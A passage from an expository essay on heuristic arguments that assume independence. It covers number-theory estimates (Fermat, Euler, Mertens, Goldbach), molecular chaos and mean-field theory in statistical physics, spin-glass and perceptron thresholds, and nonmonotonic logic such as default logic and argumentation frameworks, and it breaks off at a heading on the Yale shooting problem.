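Fermat's last theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, but a counting argument had long suggested that solutions were unlikely for $n$ above 3.

Fix $a$ and let $b$ be at most $a$. Then $a^n + b^n$ is more than $a^n$ and at most $2a^n$. Of the $a^n$ whole numbers in that range, $a$ have the form $a^n + b^n$ and about $(\sqrt[n]{2} - 1)\,a$ are $n$th powers. If being a sum of the right form has nothing to do with being an $n$th power, the expected number of matches is

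$$\frac{a \times (\sqrt[n]{2} - 1)\,a}{a^n} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{2} - 1}{a^{n-2}}.$$

The next step is to add up these numbers over all $a$. For $n = 2$, every term is the same and the total is infinite. For $n = 3$, the terms shrink like $1/a$, and the total still grows without limit, though very slowly. From $n = 4$ on, the total is finite and small. Christiano and colleagues treat the different values of $a$ as independent too. They get a probability of 1 for a solution with $n = 2$ and for one with $n = 3$, 2.8% for $n = 4$, 0.14% for $n = 5$, and 0.005% for all larger $n$ together.

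They then revise the figure for $n = 4$ step by step:

| Consideration | Probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence throughout | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with $a = 6$. The only fourth power in range is $7^4 = 2401$, and $2401 - 6^4 = 1105$ is not a fourth power. | 2.3% |
| If $a$ and $b$ share a factor, the solution is a multiple of a smaller one, so only pairs without a common factor need counting. | 1.4% |
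| Sums $a^4 + b^4$ and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range. | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5, which makes matches likelier overall. | 2.2% |

Some corrections raise the estimated chance of a solution and others lower it, but none changes the conclusion. Ruling out more small cases has a larger effect, because most of the probability comes from small numbers. After a modest number of these cases are ruled out, the chance of a solution falls to 0.01%. Fermat's proof for $n = 4$ agrees with the estimate.

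For $n = 3$ it pointed the wrong way. The argument gives about three solutions with $a$ and $b$ up to a million, and a search finds none. That alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since it would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The decisive evidence is an identity. Whenever $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$, it is also true that

$$(a^9 + 6a^6b^3 + 3a^3b^6 - b^9)^3 + (-a^9 + 3a^6b^3 + 6a^3b^6 + b^9)^3 = \bigl(3abc\,(a^6 + a^3b^3 + b^6)\bigr)^3.$$

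One solution would therefore generate another, much larger one, which would generate a third, and so on, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. According to Christiano and colleagues, a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Finding this identity takes skill, but it is much easier than proving Fermat's theorem, and mathematicians knew of it centuries before they proved the theorem.

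The equation $a^3 + b^3 = 7c^3$ has the solution $a = 5$, $b = 4$, $c = 3$, and a similar identity generates infinitely many more from it. For cubic equations like these, the slowly growing count is a better guide to the whole family than to any single equation, because some have infinitely many solutions and others have none.

### Two conjectures that the evidence seemed to favor

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers either. There are about $N^3$ ways to choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ up to $N$, and a number around $N^4$ is a fourth power with a probability of roughly $1/N^3$. Each doubling of $N$ therefore adds about the same small number of expected solutions, just as it does for Fermat's equation with $n = 3$. The heuristic count again gives infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. This time it was right. Noam Elkies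 disproved the conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest counterexample:

$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

The expected number of solutions grows at the same slow rate for Euler's equation and Fermat's cubic, so the counting argument cannot distinguish them. A search could not have distinguished them either until it reached six-digit numbers.

The Mertens conjecture had much more numerical support. Each whole number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Let $M(x)$ be the sum of the scores up to $x$. In 1897 Mertens conjectured that $M(x)$ stays between $-\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{x}$ for all $x$ above 1. But if the signs behaved like coin tosses, $M(x)$ would be a random walk. About 61% of numbers have a non-zero score, so the walk's typical distance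 from zero would be about $0.78\sqrt{x}$. With probability 1, such a walk eventually passes every fixed multiple of $\sqrt{x}$.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that $M(x)$ exceeds $1.06\sqrt{x}$ for some $x$, though nobody has found a specific example. In computations up to $10^{16}$, $M(x)$ stays within $0.6\sqrt{x}$ of zero after the first few hundred numbers. The proof only partly supports the random walk model, because it is still not known whether $M(x)$ exceeds every multiple of $\sqrt{x}$.

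### Why mathematicians trust these arguments

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why nearly everyone is sure of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. Gowers does not think this evidence is enough by itself, because some statements in number theory first fail at enormous numbers. He puts more weight on the number of ways to write each even number as such a sum.

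A random model that accounts for divisibility by small primes gives an approximate formula for the number of ways to write an even number $n$ as a sum of two primes. For example, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. If 3 divides $n$ but not the prime $p$, it cannot divide $n - p$ either, which makes $n - p$ more likely to be prime. The difference already shows in small numbers, since 96 has seven ways and 102 has eight, while 98 has three and 104 has five. For large numbers, tabulated counts agree closely with the formula.

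That agreement is stronger evidence than a check of the conjecture alone. The model could easily have predicted the wrong number of ways, whereas a large even number would probably be the sum of two primes even if the conjecture failed for some other number. The model also passes a separate test against counts of twin primes. Gowers mentions one or two subtle exceptions to the random behavior of the primes, but says mathematicians understand them well enough to remain confident in an adjusted version of the model.

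Gowers also considers what it can mean to call a fixed statement probable. He takes five consecutive digits from the middle of $2^{1200}$ and adds them to 1,000,000. Before checking, he gives the result a 7% chance of being prime, because about 7% of the numbers in that range are. The result is 1,006,441, which turns out to be prime. Goldbach's conjecture does not belong to such an obvious group. Gowers suggests that we are confident in it because an exception would be so strange that there would have to be an explanation, and experience suggests that no such explanation exists. This is a judgment about defeaters, and it cannot be derived from the random model.

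To see how widely such arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the category's conjectures. About 30% follow from Cramér's model and about 6% from the kind of count used for Fermat's equation. They think an expert could find convincing arguments for more than 90%.

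These percentages measure how often someone can find a convincing argument, not how often the arguments are right. The authors already knew which answer mathematicians expected when they looked for an argument, and they warn against taking the figures too seriously.

The choice of problems also favors the method. When structure overturns a heuristic argument, the discovery often settles the question, so the problem is no longer open. The question about pairs of consecutive primes is now an exercise, and Fermat's equation for $n = 3$ is a theorem. Gowers reports a related observation by the number theorist Don Zagier that many problems in number theory are hard precisely because solving them means proving what one would expect anyway. A list of open problems will therefore contain many that have a good heuristic argument and no known exception.

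The twin prime and Goldbach counts are better evidence because the arguments there give precise numbers that could have been wrong. They show that the method works well for the primes once someone has found the relevant structure, but they do not give a failure rate for questions where nobody has looked for structure yet. Measuring that rate would require making estimates for settled questions without knowing the answers, under fixed rules about which arguments count.

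## Independence assumptions in statistical physics

Statistical physics derives the behavior of bulk matter from that of its particles, and it comes closer than number theory to a fair test of the presumption of independence. Physicists ignored correlations because they could not do the calculations otherwise, and in several cases they published their results decades before anyone found an exact answer.

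### Fifteen billiard balls

Christiano and colleagues imagine fifteen perfectly elastic balls, each 1 cm in radius, on a frictionless table of 1 by 2 meters. Each ball starts at a random place in the left half, moving at 1 meter per second in a random direction. They ask how likely it is that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds.

Each ball's position and velocity take two numbers each, so the state of the 15 balls on the table takes 60 numbers. The starting distribution is simple, but every collision correlates the two balls involved, and soon the distribution has no short description. The heuristic argument therefore uses only the distribution of a single ball's four numbers and treats different balls as independent. It keeps the relation between a ball's own position and velocity, since a ball moving right will soon be further right.

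Between collisions the ball travels in a straight line and bounces off the walls. To get the probability of a collision in the next instant, we draw a second ball from the same distribution, calculate the probability that it is touching the first and approaching it, and multiply by 14 for the other balls. The law of elastic collisions then gives the new distribution of velocities, and we repeat the calculation in small time steps. Once the balls have spread over the table, each one hits another about every three seconds. By 20 seconds, the calculated probability that any given ball is in the left half is extremely close to 1/2, so the probability that a majority are there is also 1/2. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of balls, so the same method would work for $10^{20}$ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate even once.

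Under the approximation, a ball has an independent chance of hitting every other ball at each moment, so the bias toward the left half decays exponentially. But if all fifteen balls start out moving almost straight up and down, in separate columns, they never touch and they stay on the left. To remain near its column for $t$ seconds, a ball needs a sideways speed below roughly $1/t$, which has a probability proportional to $1/t$. For all fifteen balls, the probability is proportional to $1/t^{15}$, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so in the long run these rare starts produce most of the true bias.

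They hardly matter at 20 seconds, because the chance that all fifteen balls would drift less than 5 cm sideways is about $10^{-42}$. After an hour, ignoring the correlation would still give an excellent answer of 1/2, but it would make an estimate of the remaining bias too small by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

Christiano and colleagues add a stranger defeater. If the particles of a large system formed living things, an estimate that assumes independence would be completely wrong about that system. A proof that the estimate is accurate would therefore have to show that life is rare in the system.

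### Molecular chaos

Ludwig Boltzmann made the same assumption about gases in 1872. Let $f(x, v)$ be the density of particles at position $x$ with velocity $v$. Collisions change $f$, and their rate depends on the joint density $f_2$ of pairs of particles. The exact equation for $f_2$ involves triples, the one for triples involves groups of four, and so on. Boltzmann cut this chain off at the start by assuming that two particles about to collide are independent:

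$$f_2(x, v; x, v_*) = f(x, v)\, f(x, v_*).$$

Physicists use the term molecular chaos for the assumption that the velocities of two particles about to collide are independent. This assumption reduces an endless chain of equations to the single Boltzmann equation, which implies that the gas's entropy, $-\int f \ln f$, never decreases.

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If we reversed every velocity at some instant, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall, which Boltzmann's equation forbids. The answer is that Boltzmann assumed independence only for particles that are about to collide. These usually have no shared past, whereas particles that have just collided do. Reversing the velocities turns past collisions into future ones, so the particles about to collide are now related and the assumption no longer applies to them. In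 *One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit* (2016), Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues therefore look for the source of irreversibility in the assumptions about the initial state, and use explicit counterexamples to identify where those assumptions have to hold.

Correlations in a gas last longer than Boltzmann assumed, even when nobody reverses the particles' velocities. In the late 1960s Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated hard spheres and disks and measured how long a particle's velocity stays correlated with its starting velocity. Molecular chaos implies that this correlation decays exponentially, but they found a slow tail, proportional to $t^{-3/2}$ in three dimensions and $1/t$ in two. The tail arises because a moving particle pushes the fluid ahead of it, and some of that fluid circles round and pushes the particle from behind. Integrating the correlation over all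 times gives the rate at which particles diffuse. The integral is finite in three dimensions, but the integral of $1/t$ grows without limit, so an ordinary diffusion constant does not exist in two.

The tail weakens as the gas gets thinner, so it does not rule out a proof for very dilute gases. Oscar Lanford gave one in 1975. He considered $N$ spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ that start out almost independent, and let $N$ grow and $\varepsilon$ shrink with $N\varepsilon^2$ fixed. The average time between a particle's collisions then stays the same, while the fraction of space the spheres fill, about $N\varepsilon^3$, goes to zero. Lanford showed that the particle density approaches the solution of Boltzmann's equation, and that any fixed number of particles remain nearly independent. Two particles about to collide can be correlated only if earlier collisions link them, directly or through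 other particles. In a thin gas, such a collision requires such precisely aligned trajectories that its probability goes to zero in the limit.

His proof adds up contributions from all possible collision histories, and the sum converges only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives that average time as around a billionth of a second in ordinary air. For almost fifty years, nobody got past this limit except in special settings, such as a gas close to equilibrium.

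Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed the restriction to short times. Their proof holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They divide time into short layers. At the end of each layer they set aside the part of the distribution in which the particles are independent, which they can compare directly with Boltzmann's solution, and trace back only the histories of the correlated groups. There are at most about $C^m m^\rho$ histories with $m$ collisions and $\rho$ closed loops, for some constant $C$. The hard part was to prove that practically every loop contributes a small factor, some fixed power of $\varepsilon$. Since the proof can restrict $m$ to at most a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which grows far more slowly than any power of $1/\varepsilon$, the small factors outweigh the number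 of histories.

Their follow-up, *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), derives the equations of fluid flow from Boltzmann's equation, a step David Hilbert had asked for in 1900. The preprint *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the result covers only idealized dilute gases and that molecular chaos fails in fluids. The first objection is correct, but Deng, Hani and Ma state that limit themselves. The second is fair for water, but not for the gas in the theorem, where they assume near-independence only at the start and prove it for later times.

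Mathematicians have received the work very well. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) cites the derivation first in Yu Deng's award. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng*, a notice of another prize, more cautiously credits the three with solving "part of the problem" Hilbert posed. In January 2026 the follow-up was still a preprint. Bodineau and colleagues note that it requires smooth flows, which rules out shock waves, and that a direct derivation for fluids of ordinary density is far from understood. Full proofs for such fluids exist only when randomness is added to the particles' motion.

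### The mean field of a magnet

In the Ising model of a magnet, each site $i$ of a grid has a spin $s_i$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The energy is $E = -\sum s_i s_j$, summed over neighboring pairs, so it is lower when neighboring spins are equal. At temperature $T$, in suitable units, the probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. In a hot magnet, about half the spins point each way. Below a critical temperature, most point the same way, and the average spin $m$, called the magnetization, is no longer zero.

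On a square grid a spin has four neighbors. If their spins add up to $h$, the spin is up or down with odds $e^{h/T}$ to $e^{-h/T}$, so its average is $\tanh(h/T)$. But $h$ fluctuates, and it depends on the neighbors' own neighbors. Pierre Weiss's shortcut of 1907, in modern form, is to replace $h$ by its average, $4m$. Since all sites are alike, the spin's average must also be $m$:

$$m = \tanh(4m/T).$$

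Zero always solves this equation. For small $m$ the right-hand side is about $4m/T$, so a second, positive solution exists only if $T$ is below 4. Mean-field theory therefore predicts a critical temperature of 4. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly and found that the critical temperature is $2/\ln(1+\sqrt{2})$, or about 2.269.

The estimate is 76% too high because it treats a spin's own influence on its neighbors as if it came from elsewhere. A spin that points up pulls its neighbors up, and their pull then helps to keep it there. Hans Bethe's 1935 method avoids much of this double counting. It uses the same rule that corrected the circuit and twin prime estimates. We remove the spin, treat its neighbors as independent in its absence, and put it back. A slight magnetization shrinks by a factor of $\tanh(1/T)$ each time it passes from a spin to its neighbor, but each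 spin receives it from three others. The magnetization can sustain itself only if $3\tanh(1/T)$ is at least 1, which gives a critical temperature of $2/\ln 2$, or 2.885. The remaining error comes from closed loops in the grid, through which the neighbors still influence each other after the spin between them is removed.

| Grid | Neighbors | Mean field | Bethe | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
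| Line | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.885 | 2.269 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.933 | 4.512 |
| Four-dimensional | 8 | 8 | 6.952 | 6.680 |

The true values for the last two grids come from simulations. On a line, mean-field theory wrongly predicts a magnet. The theory becomes more accurate when each spin has more neighbors, because fluctuations in a sum of many spins tend to cancel. It becomes exact if every spin interacts equally weakly with every other.

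### Replicas and a negative entropy

In some alloys, such as copper with a little manganese, certain pairs of magnetic atoms favor agreement and others favor opposition. Physicists call these materials spin glasses. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model in which every pair among $N$ spins interacts with its own random strength:

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The couplings $J_{ij}$ between spins are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. Because every spin interacts with all the others, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick expected a mean-field treatment to be exact.

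The energy and entropy follow from $\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E/T}$ over all arrangements of the spins. The task is to average $\ln Z$ over the random strengths. Averaging $Z$ itself is easy but can mislead, since a few unusual draws with an enormous $Z$ may dominate. The replica method starts from a correct identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln Z] = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^n] - 1}{n}.$$

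When $n$ is a whole number, $Z^n$ describes $n$ copies, or replicas, of the system that share the same strengths $J_{ij}$. Averaging over the strengths removes them from the formula, which then depends only on how similar the copies are. The similarity of copies $a$ and $b$ is their overlap, the average of $s_i^a s_i^b$ over all sites. Physicists work out a formula for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and then let $n$ go to zero in it.

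That last step has no mathematical justification, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between. For instance, adding $\sin(\pi n)$ to $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ would leave its values at whole numbers unchanged but would change the limit by $\pi$. The calculation also lets $N$ go to infinity before $n$ goes to zero, and the order might matter. Finally, it requires guessing the table of overlaps between copies whose number is shrinking to zero.

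Sherrington and Kirkpatrick guessed that all pairs of copies have the same overlap $q$. This gives an equation much like the one for the magnet, $q = \mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(\sqrt{q}\,z/T)]$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. But as the temperature falls to zero, their solution gives an entropy of $-1/(2\pi)$ per spin, about $-0.16$. A negative value is impossible because entropy here measures the logarithm of the number of arrangements the system effectively explores, and that number is at least one. They reported the problem but did not know which step caused it. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless traced it to the guess about overlaps by showing that the solution is unstable at low temperatures.

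Giorgio Parisi found the repair in 1979. He sorted the copies into groups, with larger overlaps inside a group than between groups, and divided the groups into subgroups. Each further level of grouping brings the solution at zero temperature closer to a possible one:

| Levels of grouping | Energy per spin | Entropy per spin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.798 | −0.16 |
| One | −0.765 | −0.01 |
| Two | −0.764 | −0.004 |
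| Unlimited | −0.763 | 0 |

Physicists later worked out that the grouping reflects the model's many families of favorable arrangements at low temperatures. These families differ widely from one another, and two copies may settle in the same family or in different ones. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's assumption that every pair of copies has the same overlap left out this structure.

Parisi's formula still depended on the step to $n = 0$. In 2003 Francesco Guerra proved half of it by a different method. He gradually changed the model into one whose spins are independent and showed that the error in the formula is an average of squares, so it always has the same sign. Every energy in the table is therefore a lower bound on the true energy. Michel Talagrand published a proof of the other half in 2006, completing the proof of the formula.

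Marc Mézard, Parisi and Miguel Virasoro had already rederived Parisi's solution without replicas in the 1980s. Their cavity method adds one spin to a large system and assumes that, within one family, the spins interacting with the new one were independent before it was added. The method applies Bethe's idea to each family separately.

### Two thresholds

The cavity method also applies to problems with no physical material in them, such as random logical formulas. Take $N$ variables and $\alpha N$ clauses, each of which fails for one of the $2^k$ settings of $k$ randomly chosen variables. When $\alpha$ is small, some setting of the variables satisfies nearly every such formula, and when it is large, nearly none can be satisfied. The expected number of solutions is

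$$2^N (1 - 2^{-k})^{\alpha N},$$

which for $k = 3$ shrinks to zero once $\alpha$ passes 5.19. But in computer experiments the change comes at about 4.27. Between these values the average number of solutions is enormous although most formulas have none, because solutions come in clusters and a few formulas have huge numbers of them. The cavity method, applied to clusters in place of single solutions, predicts 4.267.

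*Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proves that the cavity prediction is exact whenever $k$ is above some large constant. The prediction remains unproved for $k = 3$, where the numerical evidence is best.

A similar threshold arises for the Ising perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose $N$ weights must each be $+1$ or $-1$. It must give the required answer on $M$ random patterns, and its capacity is the largest ratio $M/N$ at which some choice of weights usually succeeds. Each pattern rules out half of all choices, so on average $2^{N-M}$ remain, and the capacity cannot exceed 1. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida tried the replica method with equal overlaps and got $4/\pi$, about 1.27, which violates this bound. Werner Krauth and Mézard noticed that the entropy in this solution reaches zero at a much smaller ratio, about 0.833, and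 in 1989 proposed that ratio as the true capacity.

For a long time the rigorous results were far weaker. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) credits Kim and Roche, and Talagrand, with proofs that the capacity lies between two constants strictly between 0 and 1. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that below 0.833 the chance of success does not go to zero as $N$ grows, and others later proved that success is nearly certain there. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that above 0.833 the chance goes to zero. Ding and Sun's proof and Huang's both assume that certain explicit functions are never positive, which ordinary numerical calculations supported but did not prove.

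*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) claims to remove these assumptions, using computer arithmetic with guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. Some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper failed this check, and Shmalo had to correct that part of the argument. Nobody had independently reproduced or reviewed Shmalo's work when it appeared in July 2026. If it holds up, the 1989 prediction is also a theorem.

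The revised predictions have a good record, but the first attempts do not, since the equal-overlap guess was wrong for both the spin glass and the Ising perceptron. These models are also favorable cases, because either everything interacts weakly with everything else or the connections are random and form few short loops. The results describe nearly every random draw of strengths, clauses or patterns, which is weaker than a result about a specific system, such as one trained network.

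### Where the assumption fails

Mean-field theory is least accurate near the critical temperature $T_c$. For small $m$, the magnet's equation gives $m \approx \sqrt{3(1 - T/T_c)}$, which predicts that the magnetization grows as the square root of the distance below $T_c$. In two dimensions the exact power is 1/8, not 1/2. The mean-field solution shows no sign of this error, since its entropy is positive and $m$ stays between −1 and 1.

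Johannes van der Waals's theory of fluids also replaces a molecule's surroundings with an average. It predicts that the difference in density between a liquid and its vapor shrinks to zero as the same 1/2 power of the distance from the critical temperature. But in 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted data for eight substances and found a power close to 1/3.

In 1960 Vitaly Ginzburg showed how to find this weakness from within the theory. Let $\tau$ be the fractional distance from the critical temperature. Mean-field theory itself predicts that spins fluctuate together in patches about $\tau^{-1/2}$ wide. In $d$ dimensions, the variance of a patch's average spin is then about $\tau^{d/2 - 1}$, while $m^2$ is about $\tau$. Their ratio is

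$$\frac{\tau^{d/2-1}}{\tau} = \tau^{(d-4)/2}.$$

Above four dimensions, the neglected fluctuations become unimportant as $\tau$ goes to zero. Below four, they become larger than the magnetization, which is inconsistent with the theory's starting assumption.

Ginzburg's test doesn't help when we look for the wrong kind of order. Suppose neighboring spins on the square grid tend to point in opposite directions. Below 2.269, the same temperature at which the ordinary magnet orders, they settle into a checkerboard of alternating spins. But the same mean-field argument gives $m = \tanh(-4m/T)$, whose only solution is zero, so the magnet appears disordered at every temperature. If we allow the black and white squares separate averages, we recover the checkerboard, though mean-field theory still overestimates the transition temperature as 4. Louis Néel proposed this kind of order in the 1930s, and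 in 1949 Clifford Shull and Samuel Smart confirmed it by scattering neutrons off manganese oxide.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick made a similar mistake when they treated all pairs of copies alike, but their mistake produced an impossible number, whereas $m = 0$ looks reasonable. For real spin glasses in three dimensions, physicists have neither an exact solution nor an impossible number to guide them. Some expect Parisi's many families, others expect only one arrangement and its mirror image, and decades of simulations have not settled the question.

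## How logic and classical AI represent conclusions that can be overturned

Number theorists and physicists judge case by case when to give up an independence assumption. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have tried to write exact rules for a related kind of reasoning, in which people draw everyday conclusions and later take them back. Their systems are as precise as ordinary logic, but some allow conclusions that nobody intended.

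### Taking a conclusion back

In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If $\varphi$ follows from the premises $\Sigma$, it also follows from $\Sigma$ together with any further premises $\Sigma'$:

$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Sigma \cup \Sigma' \vdash \varphi.$$

In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and everyday reasoning lacks it. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, and if we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor point out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that we do this without giving up any premise. We still believe that Tweety is a bird and that most birds fly.

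Computer scientists needed reasoning with conclusions that can be overturned for programs that plan actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in 1969 that they had to decide what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a door does not move it, but no planner could list every such fact, so they wanted a presumption that things stay the same unless something changes them.

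In Tweety's case, we withdraw a conclusion because we learn something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) distinguishes this from withdrawing a conclusion after analyzing information we already had, which has received less attention. Heuristic arguments in mathematics are of the second kind. The definition of 1/7 already determines its decimal digits, so someone who drops the estimate that 1/10 of them are zeros has only worked out more of what the definition implies.

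### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support it in this case. Suppose an object looks red and we conclude that it is red. If a reliable witness tells us that it is white, we have a rebutting defeater. If we notice that a red lamp is shining on it, we have an undercutting one. The lamp removes our reason for thinking the object is red, but it doesn't give us a reason to think the object is some other color, because a red object would also look red under the lamp.

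A discovery can both undercut and rebut an estimate. For example, one of any two consecutive numbers is even. This undercuts the estimate of 5,239 pairs of consecutive primes and also rebuts it, since only one pair is possible. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to revise its answer about twin primes only when an argument both undermines an independence assumption and suggests another value.

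A pure undercutter is a problem for an estimator because it removes the reason for an estimate without supporting a different one. Suppose we learn that two colleagues' late mornings are related, but not whether they share a car or take turns with the keys. We can no longer justify multiplying 1/10 by 1/10 to estimate how often both are late, but we don't have a better number. Someone who only accepts or rejects conclusions could suspend judgment, but an estimator must still return a number.

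### Default logic

Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 adds rules with three parts to classical logic. The rule for birds is

$$\frac{\text{Bird}(x) : \text{Flies}(x)}{\text{Flies}(x)}$$

This rule lets us conclude that $x$ flies if $x$ is a bird and the conclusion is consistent with everything we believe. If we already know that Tweety does not fly, the consistency condition fails, so the rule does not apply.

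"Everything we believe" includes what we believe because of the default rules, so the definition is circular. Reiter handled this with the notion of an extension. A set of beliefs is an extension if we get exactly that set back when we start from the facts, draw all logical consequences, and apply every rule whose conclusion is consistent with the set. The definition gives no method for building an extension, so one has to guess a set and check it.

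Some collections of rules have several extensions. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

$$\frac{\text{Quaker}(x) : \text{Pacifist}(x)}{\text{Pacifist}(x)} \qquad \frac{\text{Republican}(x) : \neg\text{Pacifist}(x)}{\neg\text{Pacifist}(x)}$$

Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If one rule says that Quakers are normally pacifists and another says that Republicans normally are not, applying either rule to him blocks the other. The result is two extensions, or sets of conclusions the rules support, and he is a pacifist in only one of them. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner may adopt either view.

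The same conflict arises for penguins if we write "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" as two such rules. People give priority to the more specific rule, but Reiter's logic has no such principle, so whoever writes the rules must build the exception into the rule for birds or rank the rules by hand.

### What should replace monotonicity

Dov Gabbay proposed three minimum conditions that a logic should still meet if it gives up monotonicity. Kraus and colleagues took these conditions as their starting point. They write $\alpha \mathrel{|\!\sim} \beta$ for "if $\alpha$, normally $\beta$".

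| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | $\alpha \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \alpha$ |
| Cut | If $\alpha \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \beta$ and $\alpha \wedge \beta \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \gamma$, then $\alpha \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \gamma$ |
| Cautious monotony | If $\alpha \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \beta$ and $\alpha \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \gamma$, then $\alpha \wedge \beta \mathrel{\vert\!\sim} \gamma$ |

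Under cautious monotony, a new premise can remove old conclusions unless we had already concluded that premise. If we expect a bird to fly and to have feathers, seeing it fly should not make us doubt that it has feathers.

Skeptical reasoning in Reiter's logic violates this condition. Suppose that Ann is normally at home, and that if Ann or Bob is at home, Ann normally is not. Without any facts, we can apply only the first rule, so we conclude that Ann is at home, and therefore that Ann or Bob is. Now add "Ann or Bob is at home" as a fact. We can now start with the second rule instead and conclude that Ann is out. There are now two extensions, so a skeptic no longer believes that Ann is at home, although we added only what the skeptic had already concluded.

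Kraus and colleagues add conditions that include reasoning by cases. If a conclusion normally follows from $\alpha$ and also from $\beta$, then it normally follows from "$\alpha$ or $\beta$". They prove that a relation meets all the conditions exactly when some ordering of possible worlds by normality produces it. In such an ordering, $\alpha \mathrel{|\!\sim} \beta$ holds if $\beta$ is true in all the most normal worlds where $\alpha$ is true.

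Judea Pearl, and Lehmann and Magidor, showed how to get an ordering from a list of rules, by putting each world at the most normal level the rules allow. For the rules about birds and penguins there are three levels:

| Level | Tweety in these worlds |
|---|---|
| Most normal | Not a bird, or a bird that flies and is not a penguin |
| Less normal | A bird that does not fly, whether or not it is a penguin |
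| Least normal | A penguin that flies |

If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the most normal worlds left are ones where it flies. If we know that Tweety is a penguin, the most normal worlds left are on the middle level, where it does not fly. The more specific rule takes priority without anyone ranking the rules.

This method can be too cautious. If we add the rule that birds have wings, the middle level includes penguins with wings and penguins without them, so we cannot conclude that Tweety has wings. One exception has disabled every rule about birds for penguins, which logicians call the drowning problem.

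### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a representation that ignores what arguments are about and records only which ones attack which. A standard example, which Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses to show that defeaters can have defeaters, begins with a theft from a library:

- **A:** The thief looked just like Tom Grabit, so Tom stole the book.
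- **B:** Tom's mother claims that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, so the thief's looks prove nothing.
- **C:** Tom's mother has dementia, so her claim proves nothing.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. A set $S$ defends an argument if $S$ attacks all of that argument's attackers. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which $F(S) = S$, and we can compute it by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ repeatedly:

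$$F(\emptyset) = \{C\}, \qquad F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}, \qquad F(\{A, C\}) = \{A, C\}.$$

Nothing attacks C, so even the empty set defends it. C defends A by attacking B. The grounded extension is $\{A, C\}$, so we conclude that Tom stole the book. The grounded extension was $\{A\}$ until the mother spoke, then $\{B\}$ until someone mentioned the dementia.

In the Nixon diamond, the two arguments attack each other. The empty set defends neither, so the grounded extension is empty, which matches the skeptic's answer.

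### The Yale shooting problem

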